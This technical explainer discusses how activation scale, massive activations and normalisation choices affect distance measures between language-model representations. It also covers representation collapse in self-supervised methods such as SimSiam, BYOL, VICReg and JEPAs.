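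Dimensional collapse lowers CKA, but the drop depends on the squared eigenvalues, so losing a direction with little variance barely changes the score. In the example, the lost direction held half the variance, and CKA dropped to 0.71. If it had held a tenth as much variance as the other direction, CKA would have been 0.995. CCA stays at 1 because the remaining direction still matches one in the original layer perfectly.

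If one layer is constant, shuffling its rows in the permutation test changes nothing. Any index or distance that is defined for that layer, including Procrustes distance and mean squared error, therefore has the same value for all K shuffles as for the correct pairing, and the p-value is (1 + K)/(K + 1) = 1. This is the right result, because a constant layer carries no information about which input is which.

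An undefined similarity score can make a dead layer appear significantly similar. In most programming languages, a comparison with an undefined number comes out false, so a program that counts the shuffles scoring at least as high as the correct pairing counts none. It then reports the smallest possible p-value, 1/(K + 1) for K shuffles, or about 0.005 for 200. Checking that each layer's total variance is above zero before running the test prevents this error. The variance itself is also worth reporting, because a layer that has shrunk a thousandfold but kept its arrangement gets the same low p-value as an intact one.

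## The scale of activations in language models, 2019 to 2026

Mean squared error depends on how large activations are, unlike most similarity indices. Multiplying every activation by *s* multiplies the MSE by *s*². Comparing an MSE of 0.1 in one model with an MSE of 10 in another therefore requires knowing how large each model's activations are.

Suppose the coordinates average zero in both models, and their root mean square (RMS, the square root of the average squared coordinate) is 0.25 in the first model and 10 in the second. Two unrelated activations then have an MSE of about 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 in the first model and 2 × 10² = 200 in the second. The second model therefore separates its two inputs far less, even though its MSE is 100 times larger, because its MSE of 10 is only 5 percent of the MSE between unrelated activations, while the first model's MSE of 0.1 is 80 percent.

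### Differences between models, layers and modules

Activation length can differ greatly between models, even models of equal width. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares the residual streams of three models that are all 4,096 coordinates wide. Activations were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long in GPT-J 6B and Pythia 6.9B as in Llama 3.1 8B. The MSE between two activations separated by the same angle would therefore be about 23 to 404 times as large in GPT-J and Pythia as in Llama.

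Activations also get longer with depth. Their length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 8.8 in Llama and 3.7 in Pythia over the five layers that Kumar and colleagues sampled. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude as common, probably in part because it measures from the input embeddings.

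The growth occurs because the residual stream is a running sum. If *n* layers each add a vector of the same length, the sum is √*n* times as long as one of them when they are all perpendicular, and *n* times as long when they all point the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes a design that controls how each layer's output enters the stream, which in one model made the residual stream about 120 times shorter than in the baseline.

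Scale also differs between the modules of a single layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B through an early feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The token's largest coordinate rose from about 8.8 at the input to about 400 at the output. In self-other overlap experiments, distances in two modules of the same model differed twentyfold.

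Models can work with such differences because each attention or feed-forward block rescales its input first. Many current models use RMS normalisation, which replaces coordinate *j* of an activation *x* with

*wⱼ xⱼ* / √(Σ *xₖ*²/*d* + ε),

where *wⱼ* is a learned weight and ε is a tiny constant. If the whole residual stream doubles, the next block receives almost exactly the same input. Its own output then makes up a smaller share of the stream, so length isn't irrelevant, but raw length is a poor guide to what later blocks receive.

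### From anisotropy to massive activations

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh examined how the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 represent words in context. If activations were spread evenly over all directions, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words would be near 0. In GPT-2's last layer, it was close to 1. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy.

William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" can produce this effect. In GPT-2 and similar models, one to three coordinates often dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, but they were not the coordinates that mattered most for the models' behaviour.

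A single large, constant coordinate can inflate cosine similarity without affecting MSE, even in a wide layer. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates equals 200 for every input and the others are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The cosine similarity of two activations is then about 200² / (200² + 4,095) = 0.91, although they have only that one coordinate in common. The MSE is still about 2, because the two values of 200 cancel.

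Large coordinates that vary slightly can distort MSE, and language models have these too. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports individual coordinates thousands of times larger than the median. It defines a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in its layer.

| Model | Largest value | Second largest | Median |
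|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 |

These values occur in a few fixed coordinates and on a few tokens, typically the first token and sometimes a full stop, a line break or a word such as "and". In LLaMA2-7B, they are in coordinates 1,415 and 2,533, on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

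Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5 percent. The expected squared difference between two texts in this coordinate is 2 × 141², which adds 9.7 to the MSE after dividing by the 4,096 coordinates. The more ordinary coordinates that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. If the remaining coordinates are similar, together they add less than 1. So one coordinate can account for most of the distance between two texts at a token that carries a massive activation.

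Most of that distance has little to do with the model's behaviour. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero in one layer, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94 percent. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these values being large, but not on their small variations between texts, which MSE measures.

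Newer models still have massive activations. Mao and colleagues found them in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, they traced the massive activations to coordinate 894 of the input to an early feed-forward network. Random inputs to that network also produced massive activations when their largest value was in coordinate 894, so a very long activation can arise without any meaningful input. Random inputs with their largest value in either of two other coordinates did not produce them.

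The size of activations depends heavily on the model's design. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compares a Qwen-1B model with a version that multiplies each coordinate of the attention output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The longest activation in each layer had an average length of 11,854.5 in the standard model, 81 times the 146.3 in the modified one. Nearly all of the length in the standard model came from a single coordinate. Linear probes still recovered comparable information about the next word from both models when their training method could handle the large values.

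Anisotropy also varies with the model and the layer. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.394 between tokens in the last layer of healthy fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-0.6B, far below the value for GPT-2's last layer. But halfway through the original model's layers, a single direction held 99.5 percent of the variance, which pushes the effective rank close to 1 even though the model has not collapsed.

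Massive activations can also break the distance calculation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that they can make Gemma-3 numerically unstable in float16, a 16-bit number format. The largest number in this format is 65,504, so squaring a difference of more than about 256 overflows. Converting activations to 32-bit numbers before subtracting them avoids the problem.

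### Percentage change and unit length

The simplest way to compare models is to report each model's change relative to its own starting distance:

percentage change = 100 × (MSE after − MSE before) / MSE before.

This removes the difference in scale between the two original models, but not a change in scale during training. If training halves every activation, the difference a − b between any two activations also halves. The MSE squares that difference, so it falls by 75 percent from norm shrinkage alone. A percentage also doesn't show the starting distance. A drop of 50 percent means little if the two inputs were already as close as two wordings of the same question.

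Rescaling can give every token's activation the same length. Dividing an activation by its length, a/‖a‖, gives length 1, while dividing by its RMS, √*d* a/‖a‖, gives length √*d*, where *d* is the width. Wang points out that scale-invariant measures such as effective rank are the same either way. But the MSE between two activations with cosine similarity cos is (2 − 2 cos)/*d* at unit length and 2 − 2 cos at unit RMS. For a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a width of 4,096, the MSE is about 0.00005 at unit length and 0.2 at unit RMS, so a report has to state which rescaling it uses.

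Rescaling hides norm shrinkage and removes any information in the activations' lengths. Little information may often be lost this way, because *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found in seven models that the lengths are tightly concentrated and activations differ mainly in direction. Kumar and colleagues repeated their tests with and without rescaling, which shows whether a result depends on length.

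Rescaled distances still aren't comparable between models that differ in anisotropy. At unit RMS, unrelated tokens have an average MSE of 1.21 if their average cosine similarity is 0.394, but only 0.02 if it is 0.99. A measured MSE of 0.02 would therefore be very small in the first model but typical of unrelated tokens in the second.

A massive coordinate also still dominates its own token after rescaling. A coordinate of 2,622 in a layer of width 4,096 gives the activation an RMS of at least 2,622/64, or about 41. Dividing by this RMS reduces an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 to less than 0.005. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' own normalisation similarly turns such tokens into nearly constant inputs for the next block.

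### Centring and standardising

Mean-centring, already a step in computing effective rank and CKA, replaces each activation a with a − μ, where μ is the average activation over the reference inputs. In the example with a coordinate fixed at 200, centring removes that shared value and lowers the average cosine similarity from 0.91 to about 0. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports cosine similarity both before and after centring because a shift in the mean can dominate the uncentred value.

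Centring two activations on the same mean doesn't change the MSE between them, because (a − μ) − (b − μ) = a − b. Using separate means can hide a real difference. Suppose a model adds the same vector v to its activation whenever a prompt is about the model rather than someone else. Centring the two groups of prompts separately removes v, so matched prompts appear identical even though the model separates the groups perfectly.

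Standardising goes further and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the reference inputs:

(aⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ.

Rescaling every coordinate to a variance of 1 prevents any single one from dominating. Timkey and van Schijndel recommended this correction for rogue dimensions. Kim and colleagues found that without it, linear probes trained on layers 8 to 28 of the standard Qwen-1B model predicted the next word worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The correction removed most of the gap between the probes' results on this model and on the modified one, and a lower learning rate with more training closed nearly all the rest. The standard model's activations already contained the information, but the large coordinates made the probes hard to train.

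Standardising gives a coordinate with almost no variance as much weight as one with a lot. If a coordinate contains only rounding noise, standardising magnifies that noise. Wang rejects the method for monitoring training because differences in variance between coordinates are part of what a monitor should detect. The result also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the residual stream can change it. Even after standardising, correlated coordinates can hide a dimensional collapse, as they did in Hua and colleagues' rescaled encoder.

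Recomputing μ and σ for each checkpoint hides norm shrinkage, because smaller activations have smaller standard deviations. With μ and σ fixed at the original model's values, halving all activations still lowers the standardised MSE by 75 percent.

### Total variance and the distance ratio

Dividing a squared distance by the layer's total variance *T* puts it on the scale of the layer as a whole:

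‖a − b‖² / *T*.

For two inputs drawn independently from the same set, this measure averages 2 at any width or scale. Unlike standardising, it doesn't depend on the choice of axes or amplify coordinates that vary little. However, when one direction holds nearly all the variance, it can make inputs that differ in every other direction look almost identical. In the layer halfway through Qwen3-0.6B, for example, a single direction holds 99.5 percent of the variance. Two inputs that match in that direction but are unrelated in all others have an expected value of 2 × 0.005 = 0.01, which is 0.5 percent of the average for unrelated inputs.

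The distance ratio takes its yardstick from the pairs themselves. With aᵢ and bᵢ as the activations for the two versions of item i, it is

mean of ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖² over all i / mean of ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² over all i ≠ j.

Suppose the MSE is 0.8 between the two versions of an item and 4 between different items, a ratio of 0.2. Halving all activations reduces these distances to 0.2 and 1, so the ratio stays at 0.2. A method that really brings the two versions together might instead reduce the first distance to 0.2 and leave the second at 4, a ratio of 0.05. The MSE between versions falls by 75 percent in both cases, but the ratio falls only in the second.

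| Measure | Average for unrelated inputs | Effect of halving all activations | Effect of adding one vector to all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, raw or centred | 2*T*/*d* | Falls by 75% | None |
| MSE at unit RMS per token | 2 − 2 × mean cosine similarity | None | Can change greatly |
| MSE after standardising, μ and σ recomputed | 2 | None | None |
| Squared distance divided by *T*, recomputed | 2 | None | None |
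| Distance ratio | 1 | None | None |

If a layer collapses to a constant vector plus a little random noise, the two versions of an item are as far apart as two different items. The distance ratio then rises to about 1, its value for unrelated inputs, while the raw MSE can fall towards zero. If the layer is exactly constant, the ratio is undefined (0/0). The ratio can't detect norm shrinkage, so the raw distance between different items is worth reporting with it. A dominant direction can also distort the ratio, so it helps to compute the ratio both on raw activations and after rescaling each token.

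### A floor and a ceiling for distances

A distance becomes easier to read between two reference levels from the same model, layer and token position. The distance between paraphrases of one prompt serves as a floor, because it shows how much activations differ when only the wording changes. The distance between unrelated prompts serves as a ceiling. With *F* as the floor, *C* as the ceiling and *D* as the distance of interest, the position between them is

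(*D* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*).

In the opening example, the ceilings were 0.125 and 200. Suppose the floors are 0.025 and 8. The MSE of 0.1 is then 75% of the way from floor to ceiling ((0.1 − 0.025)/(0.125 − 0.025) = 0.75). The MSE of 10 is only about 1% of the way ((10 − 8)/(200 − 8) ≈ 0.01), so the second model's activations for its two prompts are barely farther apart than its activations for two wordings of one question. In practice, researchers have to measure the ceiling, because anisotropy can make it much lower than twice the squared RMS.

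The reference pairs should match the pairs of interest in length, format and final token. Otherwise the ceiling may partly measure the difference between a question mark and a full stop. A position slightly below 0 (the floor) does not prove collapse, because two prompts that differ in a single name can be closer together than two paraphrases with different sentence structures.

The floor and the ceiling both need to be measured again after training. If the distance, the floor and the ceiling all fall by 75 percent, the distance's position between them doesn't change, and the likely explanation is a change of scale. If the floor and the ceiling become nearly equal, the layer no longer separates a change of meaning from a change of wording, and the formula's result is meaningless because it divides by almost zero.

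### Choosing tokens and layers

In the language models discussed here, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same 14 tokens, their activations at those 14 positions are identical in every layer. The average distance over 20 positions then includes 14 zeros, which makes it 70 percent lower than the average over the six positions that can differ. Averaging over all positions therefore makes prompts that first differ near the end look more alike than prompts that differ near the beginning, regardless of their meaning.

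Averaging the activations over tokens before taking the distance creates a different problem, because the distance then depends partly on prompt length. Suppose one coordinate is 2,622 for the first token and near zero for the others. Its average is about 262 for a 10-token prompt and 131 for a 20-token prompt, and this difference adds 131²/4,096, or about 4.2, to the MSE. Leaving out the first token or rescaling each token before averaging greatly reduces the effect.

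*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. It uses the CKA between a model's layers to estimate how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. The table gives this estimate relative to its value in an idealised model whose layers all make unrelated contributions. The table also gives the peak length of the first token's activation as a ratio, presumably to the length of the other tokens' activations.

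| Model | Peak first-token ratio | Average of raw tokens | Average of unit-length tokens | Second token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 309.7 | 23.9% below | 41.3% below | 41.0% below |
| Gemma-3-12b | 11.0 | 17.0% above | 34.4% below | 41.6% below |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | 40.9% below | 44.3% below | 16.4% below |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 41.2% below | 41.1% below | 34.5% below |

Rescaling the tokens puts Gemma-3-12b on the same side as the other models, though it looks like an exception with raw tokens. OLMo-2-7B, whose first token is hardly longer than normal, barely changes. Using only the second token removes the first token's influence but shifts Qwen3.5-9B by more than 20 points, perhaps because almost none of the text comes before a second token.

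The last token's activation draws on the whole prompt, but one position may not represent a long answer. Liu and colleagues measure the prompt, the early part of the response and the late part separately, since training can affect one without affecting the others. The first token is also not always the one to leave out. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next in models that replace some of their attention layers with a variant that needs less compute.

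Averaging MSE over layers gives the most weight to the layers with the largest activations. If 31 layers of a 32-layer model have an MSE of 0.1 and one has an MSE of 10, the average is 0.41, and the one large layer supplies 76 percent of it. Halving the MSE in that layer lowers the average by 38 percent, while reducing the MSE to zero in all the other layers lowers it by only 24 percent.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that they then stay roughly constant until blocks near the end cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks when attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately, they appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72. If a measurement includes the tokens that carry massive activations, its average over all layers mostly reflects the layers between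 those points.

Computing the distance ratio in each layer before averaging gives all layers equal weight. If the ratio is 0.5 in each of the 32 layers, reducing the distance between versions to zero in the 31 small layers lowers the average ratio by 97 percent, but the average MSE by only 24 percent. However, the average ratio also includes layers where paraphrases are as far apart as unrelated prompts, and a change in the ratio in those layers is not evidence of a change in meaning. Plotting each layer's ratio alongside the floor and ceiling makes those layers easy to spot and exclude.

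## Collapse when training pulls two representations together, 2020 to 2026

We learn least about a network from a distance that training directly minimises. Image researchers ran into this problem with self-supervised learning, which trains an encoder (a network that turns a picture into a vector) without labels. The training program makes two altered copies of each picture, called views, by cropping it at random and distorting its colours. It then adjusts the encoder to bring its outputs for the two views closer together. The encoder should then learn to ignore the crop and the colours and keep what the views share, such as the fact that both show a dog.

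A constant output also matches every pair perfectly, so methods differ mainly in what they add to keep training away from that solution.

### SimSiam with and without stop-gradient

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, tested one of these additions in isolation. Their method, SimSiam, passes both views through the same encoder, which gives the outputs z₁ and z₂. A small extra network, the predictor, turns z₁ into p₁ and z₂ into p₂. The loss is

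−½ cos(p₁, z₂) − ½ cos(p₂, z₁),

where cos is the cosine similarity, so the lowest possible loss is −1. In the first term, stop-gradient treats z₂ as a fixed target. The update moves p₁ towards z₂ but doesn't move z₂ towards p₁. The second term does the same with the views swapped.

Chen and He trained SimSiam for 100 passes through ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, once with stop-gradient and once without, changing nothing else. Without stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached −1 and the spread of the outputs was 0. Spread here means the standard deviation of each coordinate after rescaling every output to length 1. A linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder was right 0.1 percent of the time, the same as random guessing. With stop-gradient, the spread stayed near 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of output coordinates, and the classifier was right 67.7 percent of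 the time.

SimSiam's outputs have 2,048 coordinates, so 1/√*d* is about 0.022. This is the largest average standard deviation per coordinate that vectors of length 1 can have. The squared coordinates of such a vector add up to 1, so the squared means and the variances of the *d* coordinates also add up to 1. A constant output has no variance, so the squared means make up the whole sum. If every coordinate instead has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, the variances add up to *d* × 1/*d* = 1, so the means are all zero and the outputs have no shared component. That rules out complete collapse but not dimensional collapse, because the coordinates can still vary together.

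Low accuracy doesn't prove collapse either. When Chen and He froze the predictor at its random starting weights, accuracy was 1.5 percent, but the loss stayed high because training never converged. In another run, they removed batch normalisation from the layers after the main network, and accuracy fell to 34.6 percent, again without collapse. Batch normalisation rescales each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch of pictures. Only the collapsed run had minimal loss, zero spread and chance-level accuracy together.

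### How stop-gradient works

Stop-gradient changes the updates but not the loss, so a constant output still has a loss of −1. Stop-gradient alone doesn't prevent collapse either. SimSiam collapsed when Chen and He removed the predictor and kept stop-gradient. Without the predictor, one loss term pulls z₁ towards z₂ and the other pulls z₂ towards z₁. Together they give the same update as training without stop-gradient, at half the strength.

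Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between choosing a target for each picture and training the encoder to match those targets, much as *k*-means clustering alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. Two experiments support this. Computing the targets once every 10 or 100 updates worked slightly better than computing them at every update. Using a running average of each picture's past outputs as its target gave 55.0 percent accuracy without a predictor.

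They acknowledge that this account doesn't explain why the encoder avoids collapse. They tentatively suggest that it does so because a randomly initialised network starts with varied outputs, and no update moves the targets of all pictures jointly towards a single value.

*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) offers a more specific explanation. It splits each output into a centre, which is the average output over all pictures, and a remainder specific to that picture. The network collapses when the centre dominates the outputs. With cosine similarity, each update pushes the prediction for one view in the direction of z, the target from the other view. This target equals the other view's own prediction plus the difference between z and that prediction. Averaged over pictures, the difference points against the centre of the predictions, so the updates keep shrinking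 that centre. In a variant called Mirror SimSiam, which blocks the gradient on the predictor's side instead, the corresponding difference points in the same direction as the centre, and the network collapses.

### Slow targets and negative pairs

*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) introduced BYOL, the method that SimSiam simplifies. BYOL also uses a predictor and stop-gradient, but its targets come from a second network that trails behind the first. After each update, the second network's weights ξ move a little towards the first network's weights θ:

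ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ.

With τ = 0.996, a typical value, a change in θ needs about 170 updates to reach half its effect on ξ.

The slow target helps but is not essential. According to Chen and He, the BYOL paper first reported 0.3 percent accuracy without it and described it as important for avoiding collapse. A later version reported 66.9 percent without it, with the predictor learning ten times faster. SimSiam reached 67.7 percent with no slow target. *BYOL for Audio* (2021), which applies the method to sound, also presents BYOL's avoidance of constant outputs as an empirical finding.

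If the trained network drifts towards a constant output, a slowly updated target can drift with it. Activation consistency training (ACT) for language models avoids this by using a frozen target, and a constant output can't match frozen activations that differ between inputs.

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR penalise constant outputs directly. They pull two views of one picture together and push different pictures, called negatives, apart. In the form that Jing and colleagues analyse, the loss for picture i is

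−log [exp(−‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²/2) / (exp(−‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²/2) + Σⱼ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/2))],

where zᵢ′ is the output for the other view and the sum covers the negatives. If all outputs are equal, each exponential is 1, and the loss is the logarithm of the number of pictures compared. For a batch of 4,096 pictures, that is about 8.3. If the two views match and every negative is far away, the loss is near 0. The drawback is the number of negatives needed. Chen and He note that SimCLR requires large batches, while SimSiam kept 66.1 percent accuracy with batches of 64.

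### Alignment and uniformity

*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020), by Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, separates what contrastive training does into two measurable properties. Both apply to outputs of length 1, written f(x):

alignment = mean of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² over pairs of views of the same picture,

uniformity = log of the mean of exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs of pictures.

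Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. A constant encoder has perfect alignment (0) and the worst possible uniformity (log 1 = 0). If the outputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, most pairs are nearly perpendicular and have a squared distance of about 2, so uniformity is close to −4.

Alignment and uniformity together use similar information to the distance ratio, but both are also defined when a layer gives the same output for every input. The exponential in uniformity gives most weight to pairs that are too close together, which a plain average can hide.

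Uniformity changes much only when dimensional collapse is severe. It is about −3.94 for outputs spread evenly over all 128 dimensions and about −3.88 for outputs spread evenly over only 64 of them. For outputs spread evenly around a circle, which uses two dimensions, it is about −1.6.

### The three terms of VICReg

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, addressed complete and dimensional collapse with separate penalties and did without negatives, predictor and stop-gradient. Let Z and Z′ hold the outputs for the two views of *n* pictures, with *d* coordinates each. The distance term is

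s(Z, Z′) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖².

The variance term compares the standard deviation of each coordinate j with a target of 1:

v(Z) = (1/*d*) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(j) + ε)), with ε = 0.0001.

The covariance term adds up the squared entries of the covariance matrix C that lie off its diagonal:

c(Z) = (1/*d*) Σ C(i, j)² over all i ≠ j.

The total loss is 25 s(Z, Z′) + 25 [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + c(Z) + c(Z′).

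The earlier example of activations on one line, (2, 2), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2), shows why both penalties are needed. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1.83, so the variance term is 0. The covariance between the coordinates is 3.33, so the covariance term is 11.1.

The variance term uses the standard deviation instead of the variance because the gradient of the variance approaches zero as outputs approach their mean. Bardes and colleagues warn that the outputs would then collapse. The gradient of the standard deviation doesn't fade until the spread falls to about √ε, or 0.01.

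The right loss weights depend on how the distance is scaled. The formula for s sums the squared differences over coordinates, but *Radial-VCReg* (2026), an extension of the method, gives the same formula and calls it the mean squared error (MSE). In the main experiments, the outputs had 8,192 coordinates. If each has a standard deviation of 1, unrelated pictures are 16,384 apart in squared distance but only 2 apart in MSE. A constant encoder has a total loss of 25 × 2 × 0.99 = 49.5. An encoder with varied outputs beats that only if s is below 1.98, even when its other terms are zero. With the MSE, almost any encoder that recognises matching views can do this. With the summed distance, matching views would have to be about 8,000 times closer than unrelated pictures. The weights were therefore presumably chosen for the MSE.

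Bardes and colleagues added the two penalties to several methods and measured ImageNet accuracy after 100 passes through the data.

| Method | No penalty | Variance term | Variance and covariance terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Collapse | 57.5% | 68.6% |
| SimSiam without predictor or batch normalisation | Collapse | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| SimSiam without batch normalisation | 35.1% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
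| SimSiam | 67.9% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 70.2% | 69.5% |

The variance term alone prevents complete collapse in the first two rows, and adding the covariance term gains another 9 to 11 points. The covariance term no longer helps once a method has a predictor and stop-gradient. Bardes and colleagues suspect that BYOL and SimSiam collapse very slowly, because the variance term still improves them slightly, but SimSiam's gain of 0.2 points is weak evidence for this.

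### How dimensional collapse came to light

Hua and colleagues showed dimensional collapse by plotting the outputs of an encoder with only two output coordinates. With no protection against collapse, all outputs for CIFAR-10 pictures fell on a single point, and a linear classifier on the encoder reached 28.56 percent accuracy. Batch normalisation spread the outputs along a line and raised accuracy to 69.52 percent. Removing the correlation between the two coordinates raised it to 72.45 percent. The gain from removing correlation grew from about 3 points with two coordinates to 14 points with 128, where collapse onto a line leaves far more directions unused.

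They also found that small changes can disable a constraint on variance. Batch normalisation divides each coordinate by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is its variance, so the variance afterwards is σ²/(σ² + ε). Raising ε from 0 to 0.1 let the outputs of the 128-coordinate encoder shrink again, and accuracy fell from 70.85 to 34.47 percent. Letting the network learn a scale for each coordinate after normalisation removed the constraint, and accuracy fell to 10 percent, the same as guessing. Measuring the variance of the final outputs is therefore safer than relying on a normalisation layer.

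Dimensional collapse can occur even when training uses negative pairs, which push the representations of different pictures apart. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-coordinate outputs on held-out pictures. Several of the matrix's eigenvalues had dropped to zero, meaning the outputs did not vary in the corresponding directions. The researchers identified two causes by analysing simple linear networks.

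One cause is strong alteration of the pictures. In a network with one layer of weights W, training changes the weights at the rate

dW/dt = W(Σ₀ − Σ₁),

where Σ₀ measures how much different pictures differ and Σ₁ how much views of the same picture differ. If the views differ more than the pictures along some direction, for example in colour, the weights for that direction decay towards zero. This is partly what the designers want, since they distort colours to make the encoder ignore them. It becomes a problem if a later task depends on colour, such as telling ripe fruit from unripe.

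The other cause affects only networks with more than one layer, but it affects them even when the alterations are mild. In a two-layer network, the strength σ of a direction grows at a rate proportional to σ³ if both layers have equal strength. A direction that starts at 0.1 therefore grows 1,000 times more slowly than one that starts at 1. Weak directions stay small while strong ones grow, regardless of how useful they are.

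How much collapse one finds depends heavily on the layer one measures. SimCLR has a projector, a small network between the encoder and the loss, which researchers discard after training. Jing and colleagues found that the encoder's activations collapse dimensionally when they train SimCLR without a projector, but not with one. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) says more generally that methods collapse to different degrees after the projector but not before it. It also reports that the rank of the activations predicts performance on later tasks well, an idea that RankMe turned into a score for choosing encoders.

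### Predicting hidden parts of images and text

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) extend this kind of training from matching views to prediction. One network receives an input with parts hidden and predicts the activations that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for the hidden parts. Most JEPAs use the squared distance between the predicted and actual activations as their loss.

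Dinh and Vo, whose text encoder fell to an effective rank of 1.57, argue that the squared distance works poorly when several answers are right. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the possible targets, and the remaining loss is their variance. Suppose a hidden word is equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee", and their activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The best prediction is (0, 0), which matches neither, and the squared distance is 1 either way. If the encoder moves the two words to (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), the squared distance drops to 0.01. The encoder can therefore reduce the loss by merging the alternatives, without improving the prediction.

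This affects images less, they argue, because the surrounding pixels usually leave little doubt about what a hidden patch contains. In their text experiments, the targets became highly variable for a given context and a measure of shared information between context and target stopped rising before the effective rank fell. This happened in all five repetitions, each with a different sample of 100,000 sentences.

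The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Stop-gradient prevents the loss from merging the targets directly, so it can merge them only through the trained encoder, which the target network slowly follows. The timing also depends on the learning rate. Dinh and Vo chose a schedule that slowed the collapse enough to observe it, because the text encoder collapsed too early under simpler schedules. They claim only that the training objective has to keep several plausible answers apart, not that predictive training can't work for language.

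LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, aims to rule out collapse without using stop-gradient or slow targets. It adds a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the outputs as a whole towards a bell-shaped cloud with the same width in every direction, and so penalises constant, shrunken and flattened outputs. Dinh and Vo object that SIGReg constrains only the overall distribution, not how outputs depend on context. An encoder that assigned each sentence a random point from the cloud would satisfy SIGReg. Only the prediction loss would penalise it, and for text that loss has the problem with averages.

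### Collapse hidden behind a projector

A penalty on the projector's output can also fail to fix a collapse in the encoder. *SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied JEPAs that learn to control simulated objects by predicting how a scene will change. Before training, the encoder's activation was almost the same for every input, and differences between inputs made up about 0.01 percent of its average squared length. After one pass through the data with SIGReg on the projector's output, that share was 3 to 5 percent in the encoder but 30 to 42 percent after the projector.

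The cause is batch normalisation inside the projector. It subtracts the batch average, so adding the same vector to every encoder activation leaves the projector's output unchanged. A loss computed after the projector therefore cannot reduce the component that the activations share.

SADL adds a penalty on the encoder. The supply, k, is the smaller of two scores, one for how much the encoder's activations vary relative to their full length, including the shared component, and one for how much of that variation reaches the projector's output. The demand, q, combines a similar score for the projector's output with how well that output satisfies SIGReg. The penalty is approximately (log(q/k))² when q exceeds k, and zero otherwise.

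The table gives results for one of the control models, LeWorldModel, after one pass through the data.

| Training | Share of the encoder's squared length that varies between inputs | Effective rank of the encoder | Success on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 33.2 | 21.5% |
| No penalty | 0.00% | 69.4 | 24.1% |
| SIGReg | 3.3% | 14.5 | 31.9% |
| SIGReg and SADL | 98.6% | 52.7 | 65.0% |

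The ten runs without any penalty had the highest effective rank, 69.4, although all of them had collapsed. Their variation was less than a millionth of the squared length, so this value measures rounding noise. With SIGReg alone, five of ten runs had collapsed by the end of training, and with SADL none had.

SIGReg training also lowered the effective rank from 33.2 to 14.5, while success rose from 21.5 to 31.9 percent. Rank can therefore fall without a loss of performance, especially when the earlier value described only 0.01 percent of the activation. The prediction loss was also misleading. It was higher in the collapsed runs (6.4) than with SADL (0.02), whereas in SimSiam the collapsed run had the lowest possible loss.

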